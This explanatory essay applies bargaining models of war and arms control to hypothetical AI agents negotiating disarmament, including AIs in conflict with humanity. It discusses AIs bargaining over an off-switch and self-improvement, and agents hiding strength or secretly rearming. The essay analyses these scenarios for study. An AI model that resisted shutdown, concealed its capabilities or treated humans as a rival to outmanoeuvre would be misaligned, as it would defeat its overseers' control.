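# Commitment Problems and Verifiable Disarmament among Negotiating AI Agents

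## What would it mean for AI agents to disarm, and why would they want to?

Disarmament among AI agents would mean that AI systems able to fight one another, or to fight people, agree to give up the means of fighting. No such agreement exists. Most of the theory comes from political science, where a simple bargaining model has for three decades shaped how scholars explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. The model applies fairly easily to machines because it assumes only two parties, something they both want, and the option of fighting for it.

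### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over time, rather than answering a question and stopping. It may act for a principal, meaning the person, company or government it serves, or pursue goals of its own. Arms are anything that raises an agent's chance of winning a fight. They include missiles and drones under its control, the ability to break into a rival's computers, and computing power, which an agent can use to build other arms.

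Disarmament means giving up arms, or the means of quickly rebuilding them, under an agreement. Nuclear specialists often use the word more narrowly. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, defines nuclear disarmament as "the elimination of specified weapons". The wider term is arms control, which the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* defines as limiting the quality, quantity or use of weapons by tacit or explicit agreement. Scholars usually exclude disarmament by force, such as the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s. The same exclusion makes sense for AI agents, because seizing an agent's weapons doesn't require anyone to trust a promise, so the commitment problem doesn't arise.

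Verification means establishing that the other side is keeping the agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the technical challenge as sharing proof of compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit whoever made it. An agent may sincerely intend to stay disarmed and still be unable to give its rival reason to believe it will.

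### Who would be bargaining with whom

In one setting, AI agents negotiate for states. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay from 2026, imagines rival powers using AIs to work out a deal in which everyone gives up hard power, which AI systems would then enforce. Present practice is far from that. In November 2026, the Russian news agency APN quoted the presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Formulate the Russian Position* on how AI helps him prepare for talks. He said one can ask it to draft a diplomatic agreement, then ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's concerns. AI helps with drafting here, but people still decide what to offer and what to sign.

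In another setting, AI agents with their own goals face each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists things they might bargain over, including the allocation of computing power and the written specification for a successor that they train jointly. An agreement on either could be an arms agreement, since both affect who would win a later fight.

The remaining setting puts AIs on one side and humanity on the other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein considers this case for future systems with three features: goals that conflict with human goals, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power. The third matters to his argument because much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants.

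Bargaining over real arms by autonomous AI agents is hypothetical in all three settings. Researchers have only simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that in a King's College London simulation, language models playing through international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The models had nothing at stake, so it is unclear how well the result applies to agents that would have something to lose.

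### Why fighting is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out the modern form of the puzzle of why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war is costly. They could agree in advance on whatever division of the spoils the war would produce, and keep what the fighting would destroy.

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the war destroys 20% of the prize and the winner takes the remaining 80. A wins with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B on average. Neither agent should accept less in a negotiation than it could expect from a war.

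The floors add up to 80, and the peacetime prize is 100. The difference of 20 is the bargaining surplus, the amount left to share after each side receives what it could get by fighting. Any division that gives B more than 32 and less than 52 leaves A with more than 48, so both agents do better than they would in a war.

If A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of a prize of size 1, the floors are *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the surplus is *d*, whatever the odds. For example, if the prize is 100, *d* is 0.2, and A wins with probability 0.95, the floors are 76 and 4, and any share for B between 4 and 24 is better than war for both. Both sides still have reason to make a deal, though its terms would heavily favor A.

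The model does not predict where in the range the two will settle, because that depends on who can make demands of whom. In the version Fearon analyses, one state makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer and, if it knows the least the other will accept, offers exactly that. If A made the offer and knew B's minimum, B would get 32 and A would get 68. B would have nothing to gain by fighting instead.

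An adequate explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from reaching an agreement they both prefer to fighting, or from relying on it, and many familiar explanations don't. A expects to gain 48 by attacking, but that doesn't explain the attack, because B would concede 60 rather than fight. Many scholars of international relations have argued that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. Fearon grants that this matters, but points out that by itself it doesn't explain why two parties would pass up an agreement that both prefer.

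### Why arming is a puzzle too

Weapons affect the outcome even if nobody fires them, because they change each side's floor. Suppose B spends 5 on arms and lowers A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. Fighting is now worth 40 to each, so B can hold out for at least 40 instead of 32. Spending 5 raises B's floor by 8, so B has reason to arm. A has the same reason to respond, and if A spends 5 to restore the old odds, they have spent 10 between them. If they had agreed not to arm, the odds would be the same and each would have 5 more.

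Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from this point in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They find arming puzzling for the same reason that war is, and more so because wars are rare and arming is everywhere. By their figures, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output.

The basic reason for AI agents to disarm is to save resources, since computing power and money spent guarding against a rival can't go towards an agent's other goals. Most models of war count the cost of fighting but treat arms as free. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that when arms are expensive to maintain, peace under arms can cost more than war. For example, if A and B are contesting a yearly income of 100, war would permanently destroy 20 of it, and they must together spend more than 20 every year to deter each other, then at least one of them, if patient enough, does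 better to attack and end the expense. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". When arms cost that much to maintain, disarming also removes a reason to fight.

### Why the deals fail anyway

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues against assuming that very capable agents will find their way into the bargaining range without help, because bargaining well is a distinct skill that general competence does not guarantee. The bargaining model gives a stronger reason for doubt, because even agents that make no mistakes can fail to reach a deal, and they can fail in two ways.

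One is private information, meaning facts about a side's strength, aims or conduct that the other side cannot see and that the first may gain by misreporting. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while B puts its own at 0.6. A then demands at least 72 and B at least 48, a total of 120 when there is only 100 to share. Pooling what they know would bring the estimates together. But each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word, and proving its strength may reveal the plan that the strength depends on. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at about even. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its army was, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.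 Goldstein expects the problem to be worse between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between the two to learn from. Private information also makes a disarmament deal hard to police without inspection.

The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one side would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose A offers B a share of 40 if B gives up its arms. B would prefer 40 to the 32 it expects from war. But once B has disarmed, A's chance of winning might be 0.9, and fighting would then be worth only 8 to B. A could then reduce its offer to 8, and B would have to accept. B can foresee this, so it treats the promise of 40 as a promise of 8 and keeps its weapons, or uses them while they are still worth 32. A may regret this, since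 it also loses when the deal fails, but it has no way to bind its later self. Good behaviour in ordinary dealings doesn't settle the matter either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that even where people can get assurances about how agents perform day to day, high stakes may put the agents under extreme pressure to defect. Powell specifies exactly how large a shift in power it takes to wreck a deal by comparing the shift with the bargaining surplus.

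### Prizes that cannot be divided

The AI Safety Book, in its chapter *Conflict*, adds "issue indivisibility" to the factors that might lead AI agents to fight. This means that the parties cannot split the thing they want, such as sole control of a system that only one agent can run. Fearon accepted that this is logically possible but doubted that it mattered much, because parties can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on something else. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to allocate construction contracts.

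Powell took the lottery idea further and concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose A and B cannot split a prize worth 100. War is in effect a lottery that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and it destroys a fifth of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 60 and 40, so both would prefer that agreement to war even though they cannot divide the prize.

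If B loses the draw, it has nothing, and starting the war would still be worth 32 to it. A knows this, so the value of the lottery depends on whether B can be trusted to accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem rather than a property of the prize. This seems right, and it is good news for AI agents with incompatible goals, because they don't need to find a compromise between the goals if they have a fair draw and some way of holding the loser to the result.

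### What the model assumes

Fearon assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Powell's lottery makes the last two assumptions largely unnecessary, since even an agent that enjoys risk would prefer a gamble that uses up no resources to one that does, if the odds are the same.

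The model depends more heavily on other assumptions. It treats each side as a single rational decision-maker that suffers the losses from its own wars. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are important in practice. The same problem could arise with an AI agent acting for a principal if its goals differ from those of the people it serves. The model also assumes that war is destructive. If one side could win with almost no losses, *d* would be close to zero and there would be almost nothing to bargain over, which is why Goldstein limits his analysis to opponents of broadly comparable power.

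Above all, the model assumes that each side dislikes the destruction. An agent that values its rival's losses for their own sake may not. Suppose each agent counts every unit the other holds as half a unit lost to itself. In the earlier example, the range of deals for B then shrinks from 32–52 to about 39–45. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, the range closes to a single point, and with any more spite no peaceful division satisfies both. *Freeing Thucydides* admits this exception but calls it "fairly contrived", while *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* lists intrinsically malevolent preferences among the reasons intelligent agents might still end up in conflict. The arithmetic favours *Freeing Thucydides* on the extreme case, because it takes a great deal of spite on both sides to remove every deal. But milder spite still narrows the range, and a narrow range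 is easier to miss when the two sides also disagree about who would win.

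## Why do shifts in power undermine a promise to stay disarmed?

A promise to disarm is useful only if it still holds next year, when one side may be stronger. The bargains described so far happen once, but Powell extends them over time and works out how much one side's power has to grow before the other would rather fight than wait.

### How large a shift breaks a deal

Suppose A and B share a yearly income instead of a single prize. Either can start a war at any time, and the winner keeps the whole income for good, minus the fraction that the war destroys. B is weaker but expects to grow stronger, and neither side can commit to how it will divide future income. Let δ be the value an agent puts on next year's income relative to this year's, so a patient agent has a δ close to 1. If the yearly income is 1, the whole stream is worth *T* = 1/(1 − δ).

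Let *M*(A) and *M*(B) be what A and B can each expect to get from fighting now, and let *M*′(B) be what B can expect to get from fighting next year, once it is stronger. Powell's argument has four steps.

1. To stop A from attacking now, B must offer it at least *M*(A).
2. The most B can hand over this year is the whole year's income, 1.
3. From next year on, B can get *M*′(B) by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to take less. The most it can credibly leave A is *T* − *M*′(B), which is worth δ(*T* − *M*′(B)) today.
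4. A therefore attacks if *M*(A) > 1 + δ(*T* − *M*′(B)).

Since 1 + δ*T* equals *T*, this rearranges to

δ*M*′(B) − *M*(B) > *T* − [*M*(A) + *M*(B)].

The left side is the growth in what B can secure by force, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. If the growth exceeds the surplus, no believable offer will keep A from attacking.

Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of the income and B's chance of winning is about to rise by *D*. For very patient agents, the condition reduces to *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, or *D* > *d*/(1 − *d*). In the running example *d* is 0.2, so the condition holds when *D* is greater than 0.25.

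With an income of 100 a year, fighting now is worth 48 a year to A and 32 to B. If B's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.6, B will be able to get 48 a year by fighting, which leaves up to 52 for A, so A can wait. If B's chance will rise to 0.7, B will be able to get 56, which leaves at most 44 for A, so A prefers to fight now. Even an offer of the entire first year's income would not stop A from fighting, as long as A values next year's income at more than about 93% of this year's. A promise from B to give A 50 a year would not help either, because keeping it would leave B with 50 when B could soon get 56 by fighting.

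Peace in the 0.6 case depends on who sets the terms later. A needs to expect at least 48 to keep the peace, and the possible terms give it between 32 and 52. If B can make take-it-or-leave-it offers once it is strong, it will offer 32, so a patient A will fight now. Powell reaches a similar conclusion about sudden jumps in power in an appendix. When the side gaining power also makes the offers, a jump of any size can be enough to cause fighting. The 0.25 threshold therefore applies to the case most favourable to peace.

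When a declining side starts a war for this reason, political scientists call it a preventive war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the argument that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it. He also lists Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 among the sudden shifts that made war more likely. Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War, which began that year, to illustrate private information as a cause of war, and the war may well have had both causes.

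### Striking first

Power can also shift even if neither side grows. Suppose A wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks first and *p* − *f* if B does. A will stay at peace only if it gets at least (*p* + *f*)(1 − *d*), and B only if it gets at least (1 − *p* + *f*)(1 − *d*). These amounts add up to more than the whole income when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example, if *f* is 0.1, A needs 56 and B needs 40, which leaves 4 to spare. If *f* is 0.15, they need 60 and 44, a total of 104 when only 100 is available. Each then does better by attacking than by accepting any division the other would also accept. This is pre-emptive war, and Powell shows that the mechanism is the same as before. An agent that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival.

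States have sometimes reduced this danger by moving their forces. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives the example of the French prime minister René Viviani, who ordered troops to pull back 10 km from the German border on 30 July 1914, though General Joffre later reversed the order. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1988 to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men made a surprise attack in Europe almost impossible. An agent whose main weapon is breaking into computers has no obvious equivalent, because it can attack from any distance.

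### Disarming is itself a shift in power

In the failed one-off deal, B's disarming raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, a shift above the threshold. Once B disarms, A can secure 72 by force, so B can get at most 28 by bargaining, less than the 32 it can get by fighting now. If B gave up only enough arms to raise A's chance to 0.8, it could still bargain for as much as 36. If both sides cut their arms so that the odds stayed at 0.6, power would not shift. The condition therefore rules out only disarmament that is lopsided and abrupt.

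Balanced cuts, however, make a later breakout more dangerous. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. If A has 60 and B has 40, and B builds ten more, B's chance rises from 0.4 to about 0.45. If they have first cut to 6 and 4, the same ten weapons raise B's chance from 0.4 to 0.7, and A would rather attack than let B finish. The exact figures depend on the proportional rule, but a given amount of rearming usually matters more when the existing arsenals are smaller. How many weapons B could build before A noticed depends on inspection.

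Chadefaux thinks that giving up arms can also solve the commitment problem. If B's growing power would provoke an attack, B could agree to grow less. In his model, the two sides bargain over both the prize and the resources that decide who would win a war, and war never happens, however large the shift would otherwise have been. In the example, B could stop at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.7. B wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because without the extra arms it would gain nothing by breaking the deal.

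States have limited their own power to avoid war. Choiseul, who ran French foreign policy in the 18th century, kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, with the declared aim of making war "materially impossible". An agreement between AI agents over computing power would resemble the coal and steel arrangement because it would limit what they could build as well as what they had.

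Chadefaux's result has limits, some of which he points out himself:

- The model assumes complete information, so nobody can hide a weapon.
- Knowledge and experience are hard to hand over. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill is of little use without material resources. That is plausible for AI agents too, since they can't act without computers.
- Some capabilities come in large units, like a first nuclear weapon, so the rising side may have to concede either too much or too little.
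- Many sources of power are also valuable for peaceful purposes. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and an AI agent might feel the same about computing power.
- When the same goods provide both income and power, war can occur if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does.

The agreement has to cover arms as well as the division of the prize. In *Problems of commitment in arming and war*, two agents cannot sign binding contracts on arms, so they have to keep arming even if they settle. In that model, the ability to make short-term commitments can lead to war.

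### Disarming in stages

If one large step is too dangerous, a side can take several small ones instead, but each concession could weaken it and so invite the next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this with two states that bargain over territory, where the land each held in the last round determines its odds of winning a war. He found that war never happens if the odds change smoothly with the land. A concession weakens a state but also gives it another period of peace, and there is always a demand small enough that granting it is no worse than fighting.

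When each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, the fraction of the territory that changes hands each round is *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is what war would cost the state giving up land and δ is how much that state values next year relative to this year. If war would cost it one year's income from the entire territory and δ is 0.9, then 1% of the territory changes hands each round.

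War can return if the odds of winning jump, for example when a state gains a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can be enough if the states are very patient. Powell traces this to Fearon's assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible against an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the income, and the side losing power sets the terms, war requires a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold of 0.25 as before.

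The timing of the steps matters as well as their size, because B needs to receive something for its arms while it still has them. Suppose disarming lowers B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1, and B values next year's income at 98% of this year's. If B disarms within a year, it can get at most 100 that year and 28 a year afterwards. That is worth about as much as a steady 29 a year, so B would rather fight, which is worth 32. If B's chance of winning instead falls by 0.1 a year over three years, and A lets B have all the income until disarmament is complete, the deal is worth slightly more than 32, so B can accept. A also gains, because it gets 72 a year from then on. But if A will set the terms afterwards and leave B only 8 a year, the disarmament has to take about fifteen years for B to accept.

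So disarming in stages can help, but the stages may need to be slow and the payments large. The payments are also a risk, since B could spend them on new arms. Stages do not help with a capability that an agent either has or lacks, because the agent has to give it up all at once.

Fearon found that if small changes in resources have a large effect on the odds of winning a war, the side that starts out weaker loses nearly everything through a series of peaceful concessions. If the odds respond less sharply, the concessions lead to a stable balance. An agent considering staged disarmament would want to know which case it was in before taking the first step.

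### How suddenly AI capabilities change

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift between AIs and humans: AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. He uses Fearon's result to argue that sudden gains are among the most dangerous, and he proposes capping the growth of capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems.

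He also argues that there is no obvious compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves, because even a limited right to do so produces a limited shift in power. This seems too strong, since Powell's condition allows for shifts smaller than the surplus, and slow enough improvement could stay below that limit. His other example, an off-switch, looks harder to bargain over because a working switch would transfer a great deal of power at once.

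Goldstein considers a conflict in which the AI side improves much faster than the human side. If two AI agents improve at the same rate, their odds against each other need not change. The commitment problem between them depends on how far and how quickly one can pull ahead.

Recent tests of hacking ability suggest that a large shift in power can happen within one generation of models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into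 it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If a conflict depended on a break-in like this, moving up one generation would shift the odds by far more than 0.25.

A real conflict would probably be less one-sided. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the test. A rival AI agent would defend itself. The security company Irregular also found a less abrupt change in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

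These results are compatible because an attack that needs many steps can go from hopeless to likely to succeed while the underlying skill improves only modestly. If an attacker has to get 32 independent steps right in a row, 90% reliability on each step gives a 3% chance of success, and 99% reliability gives a 72% chance. This makes Fearon's result less reassuring, because it requires the chance of winning to change smoothly, and smooth progress in skill doesn't guarantee that.

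AI hacking ability is also growing faster. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. An agent six months ahead of its rival could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long at the slower rate and about 2.4 times as long at the faster rate, so the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability.

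Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

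The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests explanations for this difference other than Anthropic pulling away from its competitors, such as Anthropic's earlier scores having been too low. Doubling the pace of progress also doesn't necessarily double the chance of winning a fight.

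A preventive attack depends on what A expects B to become, and outsiders can't easily check such forecasts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rivals whose treaty took effect at some level of capability could easily disagree about whether they had reached it, since even a well-placed evaluator could say only "plausibly".

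### Do higher stakes make a settlement more likely?

Very powerful agents might find a way to settle because a war between them would be so destructive. Powell's condition partly supports this more optimistic view. If war destroys 40% of the income instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. If it destroys half or more, no shift in power or first-strike advantage is large enough to meet the condition.

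The threshold depends on the fraction of the prize that war destroys, not on the prize's size. Suppose a war would destroy 20 however large the prize was. If the prize grows from 100 to 1,000, the loss falls from a fifth to a fiftieth of it, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Raising the stakes in this way makes war more likely. An agent that could take over its rival's data centres intact might be in this position, but one that expected nuclear retaliation would not.

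Pre-emptive wars are rare, which gives some support to the optimists. Chadefaux suggests this is because states deal with dangerous imbalances before they become urgent, often by quietly arming less than they could. It isn't clear that AI agents would have time to do the same if their capabilities changed within months.

They could also deliberately make war more costly. Goldstein recommends trade between humans and AIs for this reason. Suppose trade between A and B adds 20 a year to their income of 100, and war would end the trade and destroy 20 of the original income. War would then cost them a third of what they have, and the threshold would double to 0.5. A could accept B's rise from 0.4 to 0.7, provided A could still bargain for most of the surplus afterwards.

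## How do secrets block a disarmament deal, and how much inspection can a rival accept?

In the calculations so far, A and B know each other's strength and see each other's weapons. Real rivals often lack this information. A may not know how well B would do in a war today, and it may not find out that B is rearming until it is too late. Inspectors could help with both problems, but they may also learn things that would help A win a war, so B has a reason to refuse them even if it is keeping its promises.

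### Hidden strength

Suppose B's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.6, and only B knows which. As before, the prize is 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it, so a weak B expects 32 from fighting and a strong B expects 48. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

If A offers 48, B accepts whatever its strength, and A keeps 52. If A offers 32, a weak B accepts and A keeps 68, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 32. By making the lower offer, A gets 16 more if B is weak and 20 less if B is strong. A therefore does better on average with the lower offer if it thinks the probability that B is weak is above 20/36, or about 0.56. If A puts that probability at 0.7, it can expect 57.2 on average from the lower offer, with a 30% risk of war.

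Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A knows that war is wasteful but accepts some risk of it because the low offer is worth more on average. A more destructive war makes A more cautious. If fighting destroyed 40% of the prize, A would have to be about 77% sure that B was weak before making the low offer.

B can't solve the problem by telling A how strong it is, because a weak B would also claim to be strong, since it would gain 16 if A believed it. Fearon shows that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A generally makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless the two deal with each other often enough for B to have a reputation to protect. In his example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but three days earlier the German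 secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A claim is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice. Fearon lists five common ways for states to show they are serious: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that their leaders would be punished at home for breaking. The first two are hard to combine with disarmament. The signal also works only if a weak B would lose more by sending it than the 16 it would gain by bluffing. A strong B has little reason to send one here, because once A knows that B is strong, it will offer 48, which B could get by fighting anyway.

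B could instead show A its forces but, as with Japan in 1904, that might give away the plan its strength depends on.

Removing secrets would not end every conflict. Powell points out that in the standard models of hidden strength, a state that knew the truth about its rival would always rather settle than fight. Britain in 1939 doesn't fit these models, because its leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew more certain of what he wanted. Long wars don't fit well either. Each side usually knows what the other can do after a few years of fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In such cases the main obstacle may be the commitment problem, which better information would make clearer but not solve.

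### Secret arming

B may also hide an attempt to rearm. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make and its rival can threaten to punish. Most theories of preventive war instead treat these shifts as outside either side's control, like uneven economic growth. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment. If it can't, the investing state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

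In the running example, suppose B can spend 2 on arms that raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. B could then get 56 by fighting, which leaves at most 44 for A. If A could see B start to build, A would attack and get 48, and B would get 32 minus the 2 it spent. So B would not build, and A would not need to attack.

Now suppose A has to decide whether to attack without seeing what B has done. If A never attacked, B would build, and if B always built, A would attack. But if A always attacked, B would save its money, and then A would have no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. With these numbers, B builds five times in six and A attacks eleven times in twelve. One attack in six hits a B that has built nothing, which Debs and Monteiro call a mistaken war.

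The political scientist William Spaniel described a one-off game of this type in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thinks the game omits an obvious remedy, which is for A to pay B not to arm. B would accept a payment equal to what its new arms would bring in minus what they cost, and A wouldn't need to watch B, because B would gain nothing by building them. In the example, that payment is 54, which leaves A with 46, so A would rather fight. But if the arms cost 5 instead of 2, a payment of 51 would be enough, and A would keep 49.

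Spaniel concludes that inspectors can be useful even if they don't find everything. If they watch the places where weapons would be cheapest to build, a state that cheats has to build them somewhere more expensive, so B will accept less in return for not arming. Debs and Monteiro replied that the effect on costs deserved more study, but that a one-off game is a poor model of a rivalry in which both sides act repeatedly. They think inspection is valuable mainly for what it reveals, because a state that expects to be caught won't try to arm.

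The two views are compatible. It is hard to explain why rivals so seldom agree to inspection, when both views make it look like an easy way for A to see what B is doing.

### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman built a model to answer this question. In it, player A monitors and player B may arm. The same steps repeat each period until the game ends or B succeeds in arming.

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the period's income. The costly action could be an invasion, but it could also be sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own.
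2. B decides whether to let A monitor it. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once and has to offer B more from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. B can try again in the next period.

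Without a deal, A offers the least B will accept, and B tries to arm. Under a deal, A gives B more than that as long as A doesn't catch B arming. If B lets in no inspectors, A has to rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages.

Suppose the income is 1 per period and both sides value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. War is worth 5.5 to A and 3 to B, and it destroys the other 1.5. If B rearms, war will be worth 8 to B. Each attempt to rearm costs 0.1 and succeeds 20% of the time. With these numbers and no deal, A would rather attack at once than let B keep trying.

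A can get 5.5 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 4.5 under a deal. B can keep the deal and its 4.5, or it can cheat. One attempt in five succeeds and brings B 8. If the attempt fails and A notices, the deal ends in war and B gets 3. If it fails and A doesn't notice, B still gets 4.5. To remove B's incentive to cheat, A has to detect at least 49% of failed attempts.

In general, let *V*(A) and *V*(B) be what each side would get if the deal collapsed, *M*′(B) what war would be worth to B once it had rearmed, and *S* what is left of the total after subtracting *V*(A) and *V*(B). A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

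δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ[*M*′(B) − *V*(B)] − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. A withdraws the reward if it catches B trying to cheat or if B succeeds. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

The required detection rate depends heavily on how quickly B can rearm. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time instead of 20%, A has to detect 89% of failures. If attempts succeed more than about 32% of the time, even detecting every failure is not enough.

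The detection rate needed also depends on how much B would gain from rearming. If rearming made war worth 7.5 to B instead of 8, a detection rate of 41% would be enough at the original 20% chance of success. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. Hidden weapons matter most when arsenals are small, so full disarmament requires the most inspection.

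In the example so far, only B can cheat, but disarmament between AI agents would usually bind both sides. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in an appendix and find that the same surplus must then give both sides enough reason to comply. Suppose A could also rearm, at the same cost and with a 20% chance of success per attempt, and success would make its position worth 8.5 instead of 5.5. The detection rate each side needs against the other then rises from 49% to about 90%.

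Some weapons are easier than others to monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks unlike anything civilian. Much of what would make an AI agent dangerous is more like a cyber weapon than a warship.

### When inspectors learn too much

If A can't see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. This improves detection, but the inspectors may also learn where B's defences are weak, how many other weapons it has, or whom A could recruit as a spy. That knowledge would make war more attractive to A and less attractive to B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

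A deal with inspectors has to meet two conditions. The first is the condition above, with the higher detection rate and new values for what each side would get if the deal collapsed. Those values change because A could now punish B by attacking while it could still use what the inspectors had found.

The other condition concerns a different way out for B, which is to expel the inspectors and then arm openly. In the example, B would then have a 20% chance of getting 8 and an 80% chance of ending up in a war worth 3 to it, at a cost of 0.1. After adjusting for the delay, this is worth about 3.9 to B, so the deal has to give B at least that much and can't give A more than about 6.1. If the inspectors' findings raise A's war value above 6.1, A will do better by attacking than by keeping any deal that B would also keep. Writing *I*(A) for what war is worth to A with inspectors in place, the condition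 is

*I*(A) ≤ *T* + *k*/δ − [λ*M*′(B) + (1 − λ)*V*(B)],

where *T* is the total value, here 10.

War was worth 5.5 to A before the inspections, and B can accept a rise to at most 6.1, or about 11%. If B's chance of rearming per attempt is 30%, that limit falls to 5.6, a rise of only about 2%. A rival that can rearm quickly therefore needs closer inspection but can tolerate less of it.

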